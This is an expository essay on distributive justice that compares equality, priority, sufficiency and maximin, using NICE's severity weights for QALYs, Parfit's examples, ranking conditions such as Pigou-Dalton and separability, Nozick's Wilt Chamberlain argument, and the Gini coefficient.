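# Distributive patterns: equality, priority, sufficiency and maximin across theories of justice

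## The questions a theory of distributive justice has to answer

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy concerned with how benefits and burdens should be divided among people. Its principles apply to taxes, property law, schooling, health care and any other arrangement that affects who has more and who has less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, people for most of history thought that nature or a deity had fixed their economic positions, and the subject became a practical concern only once they saw that governments could change them. Philosophers and economists have since proposed many principles. Some give opposite answers to the same question, while others answer different questions and could be compatible.

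### A dispute over a health budget

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the public health service should pay for. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equivalent. Because money is limited, each treatment a health service adopts diverts resources from other care, as Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues point out in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (2026).

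NICE gives some QALYs more weight than others. In 2022 it replaced an older bonus for end-of-life treatments with a severity weight. It designed the new weight to reach more conditions without a greater loss to other patients, according to its *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024). As Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues describe in *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, NICE works out how many QALYs patients stand to lose compared with people of the same age and sex, and if the loss is large enough it multiplies the gain from treatment by 1.2 or 1.7. According to the Office of Health Economics study *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, the weight is 1.2 for a loss of 85 to 95 per cent, or of 12 to 18 QALYs, and 1.7 for anything above that.

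Suppose a fixed sum of money would buy either 100 QALYs for patients with a mild condition or 70 QALYs for patients in the top severity band. Maximising unweighted QALYs would direct the money to the patients with the mild condition. A severity weight of 1.7 raises the 70 QALYs to 119, so the money would go to the patients with the severe condition instead.

Members of the public whom NICE consulted disagreed about cases like this. NICE reported that most opposed extra weight for life-extending treatment of older people at the end of life. Some wanted NICE to pay more than usual to treat mild but very common conditions, because many people would benefit. NICE's published recommendations from the exercise include examining whether the burden on families and carers should affect the weighting. Norway's government has committed itself to both sides of the argument. According to Stortinget's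 *Innstilling fra helse- og omsorgskomiteen om Helse for alle*, a parliamentary committee report, its main aim is the greatest possible health gain together with a special obligation to people with the most serious conditions and the greatest needs. Those two commitments favour different options in the choice between 100 and 70.

This case involves several distinct disagreements. Someone who wants carers to count disagrees about whose lives matter to the decision. Someone who opposes extra weight for the very old may accept that the worse off should come first but measure "worse off" over a whole life, so that a 90-year-old who is about to lose nearly all of her remaining health has still done well. NICE's calculation counts only what patients stand to lose from now on. Someone who would rank 100 above 70 whatever the severity disagrees about how to distribute health, even once everyone agrees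 on whose health counts and how to measure it. And someone could accept the weights for a public body yet deny that they bind a surgeon drawing up a waiting list or a family paying for private care.

### Scope, currency, site and pattern

In *Justice Between Generations*, an article on what the living owe to future people, Page (2007) combines three of these questions by asking who should get how much of what. Page calls "who" the scope of justice, "how much" its pattern and "what" its currency, and holds that an account of our duties to others is incomplete unless it answers all three. The question about surgeons and public bodies is a fourth, which philosophers call the site of justice.

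The scope of a theory is the set of recipients whose shares count. They may be citizens of one state, all human beings, generations, or groups such as families. Vallentyne's *Distributive Justice* describes a narrow view on which people owe justice only to rational agents with whom they interact for mutual benefit. This excludes distant strangers, animals and perhaps some severely disabled people. On broad views, people owe justice to every being with the right psychological make-up, wherever it lives and, on some versions, whenever it lives.

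The currency is the good whose distribution a theory judges. Candidates include well-being, opportunities for well-being, income and other resources, and capabilities, meaning what a person is effectively able to do and be. The choice of currency determines who counts as badly off. A wheelchair user with an average income has an average share of resources but may be far less able than average to get around. A currency with several components also needs an index, a way to add them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an example in which everyone gets the same bundle of apples and oranges. People with different tastes will want to swap, so identical bundles leave them worse off than they could be.

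The site of justice is easy to confuse with its scope. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, defines the site as the kinds of things that principles of justice govern, such as institutions, rules, individual actions or character, and the scope as the range of persons who have claims on one another. John Rawls took the primary site to be the "basic structure" of society, meaning its constitution, property law, economy and other main institutions. Some of his followers argue that distributive justice stops at the border because no global basic structure exists. Abizadeh replies that this argument also needs the premise that demands of justice arise only once a basic structure is in place. If a basic structure is only a means of achieving justice, its absence is a reason to build one. The reply works because the site of justice does not by itself determine its scope.

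The remaining question is which pattern to use, meaning a rule for ranking possible distributions of the good. Four patterns dominate the literature. Under equality, a distribution is better in at least one respect when the gaps between people are smaller. Under priority, a benefit of a given size counts for more the worse off the recipient is. Sufficiency gives special importance to getting people up to a threshold of "enough". Maximin ranks distributions by how much the worst-off person has.

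### Distributions as lists of numbers

Once scope and currency are settled, a distribution is a list of numbers, one for each recipient. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss 2010) gives an example in which four items, a, b, c and d, are divided among three people. The first person gets 10 units of benefit from each item she receives. The second values a at 5, b at 23, c at 10 and d at 1. The third gets 25 units whatever the allocation. If the first person receives c, the second a and b, and the third d, the distribution is (10, 28, 25). If the first person receives everything, it is (40, 0, 25). Writing the lists in ascending order, as (10, 25, 28) and (0, 25, 40), puts the worst-off person's benefit first but no longer shows who that person is.

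A list of numbers also leaves out how people came to have what they have. Robert Nozick, a libertarian critic of patterned principles, objected that most goods already belong to particular people, so we cannot tell from an abstract list what justice demands. Others make the same objection about what people deserve. In *Equality or Priority?*, the lecture that began much of the current debate, Parfit (1995) sets these objections aside by stipulating that no one deserves more than anyone else or has a special claim. Parfit also stipulates that the same people exist in every outcome, and leaves open how far conclusions about such cases apply to the rest of life.

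Parfit's main example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would give the second child access to special treatment, while moving to a suburb would let the first child flourish. Parfit writes the city as (20, 10) and the suburb as (25, 9), with the healthy child first. The healthy child gets 5 more units in the suburb than in the city, and the other child gets 1 fewer.

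Parfit stipulates that each extra unit in these figures is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the recipient. Someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Without this condition, we could not tell whether a benefit matters more because the recipient is worse off or because the benefit is larger. The units therefore cannot be quantities of resources, since an extra hundred pounds usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. An official who gives the money to the poor for that reason alone is seeking the largest benefit. NICE's weights make sense on the same assumption, since counting a severely ill patient's QALY as 1.7 treats it as a gain of ordinary size that deserves extra weight.

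For Parfit, benefits can include improvements in health, education or length of life, not only happiness or satisfied desires. He also warns that the figures look more exact than they are, since differences in how well off people are may themselves be imprecise, not just our knowledge of them.

### What has to be comparable between people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* defines two sorts of comparison that matter here. A comparison of levels is a judgment of whether one person in one outcome is at least as well off as another person in the same or another outcome. A comparison of differences is a judgment of whether the gap between two such levels is at least as large as the gap between two others. We need the second sort to say that one person gains more than another loses.

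Maximin requires only comparisons of levels. If the four numbers in Nagel's case keep their order but change from 9, 10, 20 and 25 to 1, 18, 20 and 21, the city becomes (20, 18) and the suburb (21, 1). The worst-off child still does better in the city, so maximin still ranks the city higher. But the suburb's total, which was higher by 34 to 30, is now lower by 22 to 38.

The ranking by sum, by contrast, depends only on the sizes of gains and losses. Adding 100 to the second child's number in both outcomes gives (20, 110) and (25, 109). The gains and losses are unchanged, so the suburb still leads by 4. But the healthy child is now the worse off, so maximin now favours the suburb. A person who can compare gains and losses but doesn't know who is better off can therefore apply the sum but not maximin.

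Priority requires comparing both differences and levels of well-being, because how much a benefit counts depends on its size and on how well off the recipient is. Equality also requires comparing differences if it is to measure the size of a gap, and sufficiency requires knowing where each person stands relative to the threshold. Particular formulas can require more. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, note that the Atkinson class, a family of formulas well known in economics, requires comparisons of ratios, such as "twice as well off". Theorists also commonly require that rankings stay the same when only the unit of measurement changes. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, notes that once levels can be negative as well as positive, this requirement excludes some reasonable-looking versions of priority, even when ratios are meaningful. Nebel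 thinks one can reasonably reject the requirement, because it treats a real doubling of everyone's well-being like a halving of the unit.

### Five conditions on a ranking

Economists and philosophers test a pattern by asking which general conditions its ranking satisfies. Five of them do most of the work.

Under anonymity, swapping who has which share doesn't change how good a distribution is, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) are equally good. This makes the ranking impartial among those within the theory's scope.

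Under the Pareto condition, a distribution is better if someone gains and nobody loses, so a move from (3, 8) to (3, 9) is an improvement. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) calls this strong Pareto and distinguishes it from weak Pareto, which applies only when everybody gains, as in a move from (3, 8) to (4, 9). Endriss observes that we can apply the condition without comparing one person with another. But it settles little. It does not rank (3, 8) against (5, 5), where one person gains and the other loses, and an outcome in which one person owns everything can pass the test.

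The Pigou-Dalton condition deals with conflicts, but only simple ones. Arthur Pigou suggested it in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920, and it became central to how economists measure income inequality. Moving 3 units from the better-off person in (2, 10) to the other gives (5, 7), which the condition ranks as better. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, states the limits exactly. The loser must give up exactly what the gainer receives, everyone else's level must stay the same, and the person who began with more must not end with less than the other. In symbols, if the higher level is *h*, the lower level is *l* and the amount moved is *d*, then *h* − *d* must be at least *l* + *d*. The condition therefore does not cover a transfer in which the gainer receives less than the loser gives up, such as one from (2, 10) to (4, 7).

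Together with anonymity, the Pigou-Dalton principle implies that some transfers are improvements even though they reverse the two people's order. Moving one unit turns (2, 10) into (3, 9), which is an improvement by Pigou-Dalton. By anonymity, (9, 3) is as good as (3, 9), so moving 7 units to turn (2, 10) into (9, 3) is an improvement too. Adler's version of the principle requires that a Pigou-Dalton transfer make things better, whereas *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* requires only that it not make things worse, which even a ranking that ignores distribution can satisfy. "Pigou-Dalton" here means the stronger requirement.

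Separability requires that if a person's level is the same in both options, it should not affect how the options rank. Suppose we judge (5, 5, 5) better than (10, 3, 5). The third person is at 5 either way, so separability commits us to judging (5, 5, 80) better than (10, 3, 80) as well. Adler stresses that separability is logically independent of Pigou-Dalton. For example, we could rank distributions by multiplying the lowest level by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adding the results. This ranking satisfies Pigou-Dalton because the weights fall as levels rise, but it violates separability. It places (5, 5, 5) above (10, 3, 5) by 30 to 29, but (10, 3, 80) above (5, 5, 80) by 109 to 105. Raising the third person to 80 moves the person at 10 from the top position to the middle, where her units count double.

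Continuity rules out sudden jumps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), if one distribution is better than another, then any distribution close enough to the first must also be better than the other. A rule that looks only at how many people reach a level of 10 violates this condition. It ranks (10, 4) above (9, 9) because one person reaches 10 instead of none, but that advantage disappears if the first person's level falls even slightly, to 9.99 for example. NICE's severity bands also create a jump. Setting aside the test in absolute QALYs, a treatment that brings 10 QALYs counts as 12 when patients stand to lose 94.9 per cent of their expected health and as 17 when they stand to lose 95.1 per cent.

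### The sum as a baseline

The simplest ranking adds up the numbers and puts the larger total first. Utilitarians apply it to well-being and hold that nothing else matters in comparing outcomes. For a fixed group of people, maximising the total is the same as maximising the average. The sum satisfies anonymity, Pareto, separability and continuity. It fails Pigou-Dalton because it ranks (2, 10) and (5, 7) as equally good, since both total 12. The sum is a useful baseline because a pattern that departs from it must either reject one of the four conditions it satisfies or add some concern for who gets the benefit.

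Endriss illustrates how the sum ignores distribution with a two-person example in which (101, 0) ranks above (50, 50) because its total is one unit higher. In practice, though, maximizing the total often favors the worse off, because resources usually do more good for people who have little. Page therefore calls utilitarians "accidental" egalitarians. This overlap with egalitarianism depends on the worse off being the people whose help adds most to the total. In Nagel's example, helping the handicapped child adds less than moving the family to the suburb, so maximizing the total favors the suburb.

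## What a distributive pattern fixes and what it leaves open

A distribution among *n* recipients is a list (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ), where each *x* is one recipient's level. A distributive pattern is a rule that takes a set of such lists and returns either a ranking of them, with ties allowed, or the best list in the set. Ranking the lists by their sums is one such rule. A pattern uses only the recipients' levels and no other facts about them. Maximin and the sum rank Nagel's city and suburb in opposite ways, but each would keep its ranking if the same numbers described pensioners or bank balances.

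A complete ranking of a finite set of options always yields a best option, or several tied ones, but a rule that picks the best option may not rank the rest. The rule "give everyone the same" selects (5, 5) from a set that also contains (4, 6) and (1, 9). It leaves those two unranked, and it selects nothing if (5, 5) is unavailable. Parfit points out that an egalitarian who wants to rank unequal lists also has to judge how bad different kinds of inequality are. Priority likewise needs a rate at which benefits lose weight as levels rise, and sufficiency needs a threshold. Priority is therefore a family of rules, and two people who both accept it may still rank the same pair of options differently.

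### Six blanks

A pattern leaves open the currency, the scope and the site. It also leaves open the period over which to measure people's levels, how much the ranking should count against other values, and why anyone should accept it.

Whether a distribution fits a pattern can depend on the period over which it is measured. Suppose two people have incomes of (8, 2) this year and (2, 8) next year. Each year is unequal, but over both years they have (10, 10), so someone who wants equal yearly incomes would object to both years, while someone who wants equal lifetime incomes may not object at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on distributive justice also describes "starting-gate" principles, which require equal wealth at some initial point and then let people do what they like with it. Strict egalitarians usually prefer equal income in every period, because starting-gate principles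 can lead to large inequalities. Even equal incomes allow wealth to diverge if some people save more than others. Starting-gate principles can also require more redistribution than they first appear to, because children's starts depend on their parents' means. Equal starts for each generation would often require transfers to parents who had lost their money or never made any.

A person can hold a pattern strongly, believing that we ought to choose the distribution it ranks best, or weakly, believing only that this distribution is better in one respect. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 150; half at 199 and half at 200; half at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cared only about equality would rank the first outcome best, and a utilitarian would rank it worst, since its average is 150 and the others average 199.5 and 150.5. Most people who value both equality and total benefit would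 rank it in the middle. They would accept a gap of 1 for a large gain in the average, but not a gap of 99 for a gain of half a unit. Between those extremes, Parfit finds no principled way to weigh equality against total benefit, and thinks people can only say which trade-off seems right.

People can also accept the same ranking for different reasons. Parfit separates telic egalitarians, who think inequality bad in itself, from deontic egalitarians, who think we should aim for equality for some other moral reason, such as a right to equal shares. The two disagree about inequalities that nobody can prevent or change, such as some people being born healthier or more talented than others. A telic egalitarian can regret these inequalities, while a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice without wrongdoing. Others favour equality only because inequality can cause envy or conflict or put some people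 in the power of others, so they have no reason to want equality where those effects are absent.

### Ideal patterns, midlevel principles and presumptions

Someone may recommend an equal split without believing in equality as a pattern. In *Limitarianism* (2021), Timmer distinguishes three roles that a distributive principle can play. Timmer is writing about the view that nobody should have wealth above some limit, but the distinction applies to other principles too.

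An ideal pattern specifies the distribution that a just society must achieve or pursue, assuming we know the relevant facts. A midlevel principle connects moral theory with the policies and institutions of a particular time and place. People with different theories can agree on one. For example, prioritarians want to end poverty because benefits count for more when they go to people who are badly off, while sufficientarians want to end it because the poor fall below the threshold of enough, but both can support the same programme. Officials then have to balance the principle against other commitments, administrative limits, incentives and public support. NICE's severity weights look like a midlevel principle. Nobody would derive the figures 1.2 and 1.7 from a theory of justice, and people who disagree about equality and priority could still accept them.

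A presumption is a rule for acting without the relevant facts, as when courts treat a defendant as innocent until proven guilty. In Timmer's example, Jesse wants to divide four units of goods between Adam and Eve according to who writes the longer poem, but the poems are lost before he can read them. If Adam gets *a* units and was due *t*, the error is the difference between *a* and *t*. Since *t* could be anything from 0 to 4, the largest possible error is *a* or 4 − *a*, whichever is greater. That is 2 units for an equal split, 3 units if one person gets three and the other gets one, and 4 units if one person gets everything. Jesse therefore divides the goods equally to keep the largest possible error as small as he can, even though he may well believe that Adam and Eve are not equally deserving.

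The argument works only for someone who is cautious about large errors. Suppose the writer of the longer poem was due all four units, and Jesse thinks Adam and Eve equally likely to have written it. Under (4, 0) he is either exactly right or wrong by 4, under (3, 1) he is wrong by 1 or by 3, and under (2, 2) he is always wrong by 2. The average error is 2 in every case. Timmer accepts that the argument depends on caution and defines a presumption as a risk-averse principle.

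If the poems turn up, the presumption no longer applies and Jesse should go by length. Someone who accepts equality as a pattern would still think (2, 2) better in one respect. Parfit describes a similar test for people who favour equal division only because unequal shares might involve favouritism. In his example, officials openly try to divide some public goods equally, but their procedure innocently fails, leaving the shares unequal. Someone who thinks that everyone should have an equal share has a reason to correct the result, but someone who wanted equality only as a guard against bias does not.

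### Whose claims count, and how to weigh them

*How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields, 2025) distinguishes the bounds of justice from its demands. Currency, scope and site concern the bounds, meaning which claims are claims of justice at all. For example, a lonely citizen cannot demand that the state supply her with a best friend, however much she would benefit. Pattern concerns the demands, meaning how to decide between the claims that do count. Axelsen and Shields argue that bounds and demands are logically independent, so people can agree about either one while disagreeing about the other.

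Egalitarians can disagree about whether borders matter to justice. Statists hold that people owe duties of justice only to fellow citizens, and cosmopolitans deny this. Suppose two citizens are at 10 and two foreigners are at 2. The statist applies equality to (10, 10) and finds nothing to correct, while the cosmopolitan applies it to (10, 10, 2, 2) and finds a large inequality. Egalitarians can also disagree about the site of equality, meaning what it governs. If a worker bargains hard for higher pay than everyone else, some will think she acts unjustly, and others will think equality governs only society's basic institutions. They can also disagree about the currency, meaning what should be equal. A person who is as rich as her neighbour but less cheerful has a complaint if the currency is welfare, but not if it is resources.

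The two sorts of question also call for different arguments. Nagel defends statism by arguing that duties of justice arise only between people who coerce one another through laws written and enforced in their name. He can grant that people abroad are much poorer than the poor at home and still deny that they have claims of justice, so a critic has to attack the connection between coercion and justice. The size of a foreigner's need is relevant, however, for someone who merely gives compatriots extra weight. If a gain to a compatriot counts five times as much as an equal gain to a foreigner, then 6 units for a foreigner outweigh 1 unit for a compatriot.

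One might object to this comparison that a bound is only the extreme case of a weight, with the claims of outsiders multiplied by zero. Axelsen and Shields concede that a zero weight and a bound would lead to the same verdicts, and that the zero weight is the simpler idea. But they answer that only a bound explains why the excluded claims do not count, which is that justice does not cover them. That answer seems too quick, because the argument about coercion explains the exclusion in Nagel's theory, and someone who gave foreigners' claims a weight of zero could appeal to the same argument.

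The mathematics of the patterns gives a better reason to distinguish the two. A zero weight makes sense when a rule adds up weighted benefits, but maximin has no weights to set at zero. Multiplying the foreigners' levels by zero would turn (10, 10, 2, 2) into (10, 10, 0, 0), which leaves the foreigners as the worst off and gives them first claim on everything. To ignore them, a statist who accepts maximin has to delete their numbers before applying the rule, which amounts to setting a bound. Zero weights also violate anonymity. If we add up benefits and count only the citizen's, then (10, 2), with the citizen first, ranks above (2, 10), even though the two people have only swapped shares. A statist who deletes the foreigner's number first can apply an anonymous rule to whoever remains.

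Although pattern and scope are logically independent, the reasons for a pattern can still favour a particular scope. Parfit asks why, if inequality is bad in itself, it should matter where or when people live. A telic egalitarian then has reason to regret that Inca peasants and Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people today. Parfit thinks it coherent, but implausible, to say that inequality is bad in itself only between groups that have some connection. Also, not every restriction in a theory is clearly part of the pattern or clearly separate from it. Axelsen and Shields suggest that the threshold in a sufficiency view may work better as a bound than as a pattern, and Susan Hurley has argued that the aim of neutralising luck can help settle what to redistribute but not how.

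### Nozick's classification

The word "patterned" has an older and wider use in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick sorts principles by the information they require. His own entitlement theory is historical, because the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. A person is entitled to something if she acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or received it by a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. A further principle covers correcting past injustices. If everyone is entitled to what they have, the distribution is just, regardless of who has how much.

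Under end-state principles, by contrast, the justice of a distribution depends only on who has how much. These principles therefore satisfy anonymity, which means that two distributions with the same profile are equally just, whoever occupies the positions. Nozick regards this as a defect. He imagines a socialist who thinks workers are entitled to the full product of their labour. In this socialist's society, the owners of capital receive what he thinks the workers should have, and the workers receive what he thinks the owners should have. He would not accept that this distribution is just merely because its profile matches the one he wants.

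The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives a sharper example. Three people could have incomes of (12, 10, 9), (4, 22, 13) or (20, 8, 8). Maximising the total selects the second list, which totals 39. Equality and maximin both select the first list, which has the smallest gaps and the highest minimum. But the lists also have different histories. The second list results when the first person is a slave of the second and the third person works as overseer. The first list results when the other two exploit her in this way for one week in each month, and the third list results when she is free. It would be absurd to choose between these outcomes by income alone.

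The example refutes the view that a ranking of incomes is the whole of justice, but it is a much weaker objection to a theory in which the ranking is one part. In Rawls's theory, equal basic liberties take precedence over the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. A Rawlsian would therefore reject both forms of slavery before comparing any incomes.

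Nozick calls a principle patterned if people's shares must vary with some natural feature, such as moral merit, need, effort or usefulness to society, or with a weighted combination of such features. To apply such a principle, we need to know who has the feature as well as how much each person holds. Distribution by desert is therefore patterned, and it is also historical, because what people deserve depends on what they have done. Distribution by IQ would be patterned but not historical. Holdings under the entitlement theory follow no single feature, since some people earn their money while others win it at gambling, inherit it, receive it as interest or find it in the street.

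| Principle | Facts needed to apply it | Nozick's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Equality, priority, maximin or the sum | Everyone's level | End-state |
| Sufficiency with one threshold for all | Everyone's level | End-state |
| Distribution by IQ | Levels and each person's IQ | Patterned, not historical |
| Distribution by moral merit | Levels and each person's merit | Patterned and historical |
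| Entitlement theory | How each holding came about | Historical, not patterned |

Sufficiency can move from one row to another if its threshold is higher for people with greater needs. We must then know what each person needs to apply the principle, and Nozick counts distribution according to need as patterned.

Nozick then extends "pattern" to cover the overall designs that combinations of end-state principles produce. The philosopher David Schmidtz remarks that by the end of the discussion the two categories of historical and patterned principles have become three or perhaps four. He agrees that principles that consider only a distribution at one moment have a major problem, but points out that not all patterned principles are of that sort. Nozick's usage also treats desert as a typical pattern, whereas the definition at the start of this section excludes it because a list of levels does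 not record what anyone deserves.

### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Nozick's best-known argument applies to both end-state and patterned principles. It concerns Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star whom every team wants, and runs as follows.

1. Some distribution, D1, is just. The reader may pick any she likes, such as equal shares.
2. Under D1, people are entitled to control what they hold.
3. Over a season, a million fans each freely put 25 cents of the ticket price into a box with Chamberlain's name on it. He receives $250,000, and the result is a new distribution, D2.
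4. Nobody else had a claim of justice on that money, and everybody else still has their own share.
5. Whatever arises from a just distribution by just steps is itself just.
6. Therefore D2 is just.

It follows that D1 was not the only just distribution, as an MIT OpenCourseWare handout spells out. If everyone began with $1,000, each fan now has $999.75 and Chamberlain has $251,000, so equality cannot be necessary for justice. Nozick concludes more broadly that to preserve any such principle, a government would have to keep interfering in people's lives, either by forbidding transfers or by taking back what people had chosen to transfer. He doubts that people could preserve a pattern voluntarily, because they would all have to want this more than anything else, know which of their own actions would upset the pattern, and coordinate with strangers.

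The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick interprets this as a charge of inconsistency rather than an assertion that liberty matters more than equality. On this reading, the defender of a pattern first declares people's holdings just, then takes away the results when they use those holdings harmlessly. The left-libertarian Hillel Steiner said that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created".

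The most vulnerable premise is that people under D1 had full control over their shares. D1 lists only amounts, so it does not settle which rights come with them. An egalitarian can say that the fans were always free to buy tickets, but that Chamberlain was only ever entitled to the payment after tax, so the tax takes nothing that anyone had a right to keep. People can still do a great deal with money that the government taxes when it changes hands, including buying tickets, which answers Nozick's question of what the shares were for if people could not do something with them. Nozick also notes that patterned principles do not give people the right to choose what to do with what they have, which is close to admitting that a defender of such a principle need not accept the premise.

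G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic, challenged the claim that third parties lose nothing. Great wealth can give its owner power over other people, which is a reason to limit holdings however the owner acquired them. Cohen also pointed out that fans may be willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play without being willing to pay it *to Chamberlain*. In an egalitarian society, they might decide that seeing him play isn't worth the resulting class divisions.

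Cohen's objection to the premise about just steps is less successful. In his example, a rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour innocently takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the neighbour does not own the pin. The Stanford entry replies that Nozick never thought the absence of injustice was enough to transfer a right, and that a just transfer requires something like informed and voluntary dealing. The reply is fair, but Nozick declined to state his principles of acquisition and transfer, so the idea that Chamberlain gains full ownership of the money, free of tax, rests largely on the reader's intuition.

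Patterns also differ in how much exchange they permit. Course notes from Pomona College point out that a very strict egalitarianism would forbid people to pay to watch basketball, but that most patterns would not obviously do so. Sufficiency gives no reason to object to the ticket sales while everyone remains above the threshold. A starting-gate principle allows any later inequality that fair dealing produces, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* credit Steiner with observing that Nozick's arguments have no force against a one-time initial assignment of holdings. If the currency is well-being, the sales may even be a Pareto improvement, since the fans value the game more than their 25 cents and Chamberlain is richer.

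This helps the defenders of patterns less than it seems to, because Nozick does not need to claim that they would ban the sales. While the $250,000 is spread among a million moderately prosperous fans, a government may have no effective way to collect it for the poor. Once Chamberlain has it all, the government can easily tax it. If the proceeds would raise the lowest level, maximin ranks the taxed outcome above D2, even if it also ranks D2 above D1. People will then spend their new holdings, and the government will have to intervene again. Sufficiency requires such intervention only while someone lacks enough, whereas maximin requires it whenever it could raise the minimum.

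Rawls answered that the difference principle guides the design of the basic structure, including the tax system, so as to raise the lifetime prospects of the least advantaged. It does not apply to each day's holdings. Under a known tax rate of 70 per cent, Chamberlain would know in advance that he would keep only $75,000 of his $250,000, so the government breaks no promise when it collects the other $175,000. Rawls wrote that taxes and restrictions "are all in principle foreseeable".

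The Stanford entry on Nozick disputes this. Tastes, skills and opportunities change unpredictably, so a government that keeps trying to maximise the prospects of the worst off must keep changing the rules, and Rawls conceded that the basic structure always needs adjustment. Some people will then lose what the old rules had promised them. This reply shows that some expectations will fail, but not that anyone must lose money she already holds. A legislature can apply a new tax rate only to future income. How much disruption follows depends on how quickly the government must restore the pattern, which a pattern leaves open. A principle about lifetime prospects can tolerate years of deviation that a principle about monthly incomes could not.

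Nozick has a separate argument that applies even to foreseeable taxes. He holds that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour, because taking the earnings of five hours' work is like making someone work five hours for another person's purposes. This argument depends on people having a prior right to their full pre-tax earnings, and Nozick admits that his book offers no precise theory of the moral basis of such rights.

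His theory is also hard to apply to actual property, because theft, conquest and slavery lie behind many present holdings and nobody can trace what each person would have had without them. Nozick accepts that, until someone works out how to rectify past injustice, his theory can be used to condemn a particular scheme of welfare payments only if it is clear that rectification could not justify the scheme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on distributive justice, he suggests that the difference principle might be the best way to put rectification into practice. The principle would then be something like Timmer's presumption, a rule to follow because the history is missing.

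## Equality as a pattern

Equality is the simplest pattern to apply once we set aside how people came by their holdings. Under this pattern, smaller gaps between people are better in at least one respect, however well or badly off everyone is. Judged by equality alone, a distribution of (5, 5) for two people is as good as (50, 50) and better than (50, 60).

Equality is a distributive pattern only when it means equal shares of some good, and many people who call themselves egalitarians mean something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) says that most contemporary political theorists accept "basic equality", the idea that all human beings have equal moral worth. Utilitarians can accept it too, since they count everyone's benefits alike, and still rank (101, 0) above (50, 50). The entry also distinguishes people who want equal shares from relational egalitarians,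 who want a community without hierarchy or domination.

### Measuring inequality

Strict equality does not rank unequal distributions, so it gives no reason to prefer (5, 5, 6) to (1, 1, 14). Anyone who thinks (1, 1, 14) is worse needs a measure of inequality.

The most familiar measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use mainly for incomes. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

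G = (Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (2*n*²μ)

Here *n* is the number of people, μ is their average level, and |xᵢ − xⱼ| is the size of the gap between two people. In (1, 4, 10) the gaps are 3, 6 and 9, which add up to 18. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 36. The average level is 5, so the denominator is 2 × 9 × 5 = 90, and the Gini coefficient is 36/90 = 0.4. Full equality gives 0. If one person has everything, the coefficient approaches 1 as the population grows.

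Dividing 36 by *n*² gives an average gap of 4, and dividing that by twice the average level gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4. The second division makes the Gini a measure of relative inequality. If everyone's level doubles, to (2, 8, 20), every gap doubles too, but the coefficient is still 0.4. If everyone gains 5, giving (6, 9, 15), the gaps stay the same but the coefficient falls to 0.2.

Egalitarians can reasonably object to this. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin compares a situation where some people are at 20 and others at 10 with one where some are at 2,000 and others at 1,000. He finds it hard to deny that inequality is worse in the richer situation, where the gap is 1,000 instead of 10. Yet if the groups are of equal size, the Gini coefficient is one-sixth in both. Ratios make some sense for income, since a gap of a hundred pounds usually matters less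 between two rich people than between two poor ones. That reason doesn't apply when each unit is an equal benefit, as in Parfit's examples. The Gini is also undefined when the average level is zero, which can happen if some lives are bad enough to count as negative. The average gap is therefore the safer of the two measures for well-being.

### Weighing equality against total benefit

Someone who cared only about gaps would see no reason to prefer everyone at 50 to everyone at 5, so Parfit concludes that equality cannot plausibly be anyone's only value. Joseph Raz, whom Gustafsson cites, reaches a similar conclusion because he finds it implausible that distributing something equally has any value if the thing itself is neither good nor bad. Most egalitarians are therefore pluralists, who value both equality and benefits.

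Parfit gives no formula for combining the two values, but a simple one shows what the weighing involves. Take the average level and subtract the average gap multiplied by a weight, *w*:

value = average level − *w* × average gap

When a large population is split into two equal groups, half of all pairs have one person from each group, so the average gap is half the distance between the groups. With a weight of 0.4, Parfit's three outcomes score as follows.

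| Outcome | Average level | Average gap | Value when *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Half at 199, half at 200 | 199.5 | 0.5 | 199.3 |
| Half at 101, half at 200 | 150.5 | 49.5 | 130.7 |

The outcome with everyone at 150 ranks in the middle, where Parfit expects most pluralists to put it. But every weight between about 0.01 and 99 produces this order, so accepting it shows little about how much someone cares about equality. In a harder case, Parfit compares everyone at 150 with half at *N* and half at 200, and asks how low *N* must fall before the equal outcome is better. He suggests that it may be hard to say which outcome is better when *N* is between about 120 and 150. On this formula, the two outcomes tie at *N* = 120 if the weight is 0.25 and at *N* = 150 if it is 1. Someone who is unsure over that whole range is therefore undecided between weights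 that differ by a factor of four.

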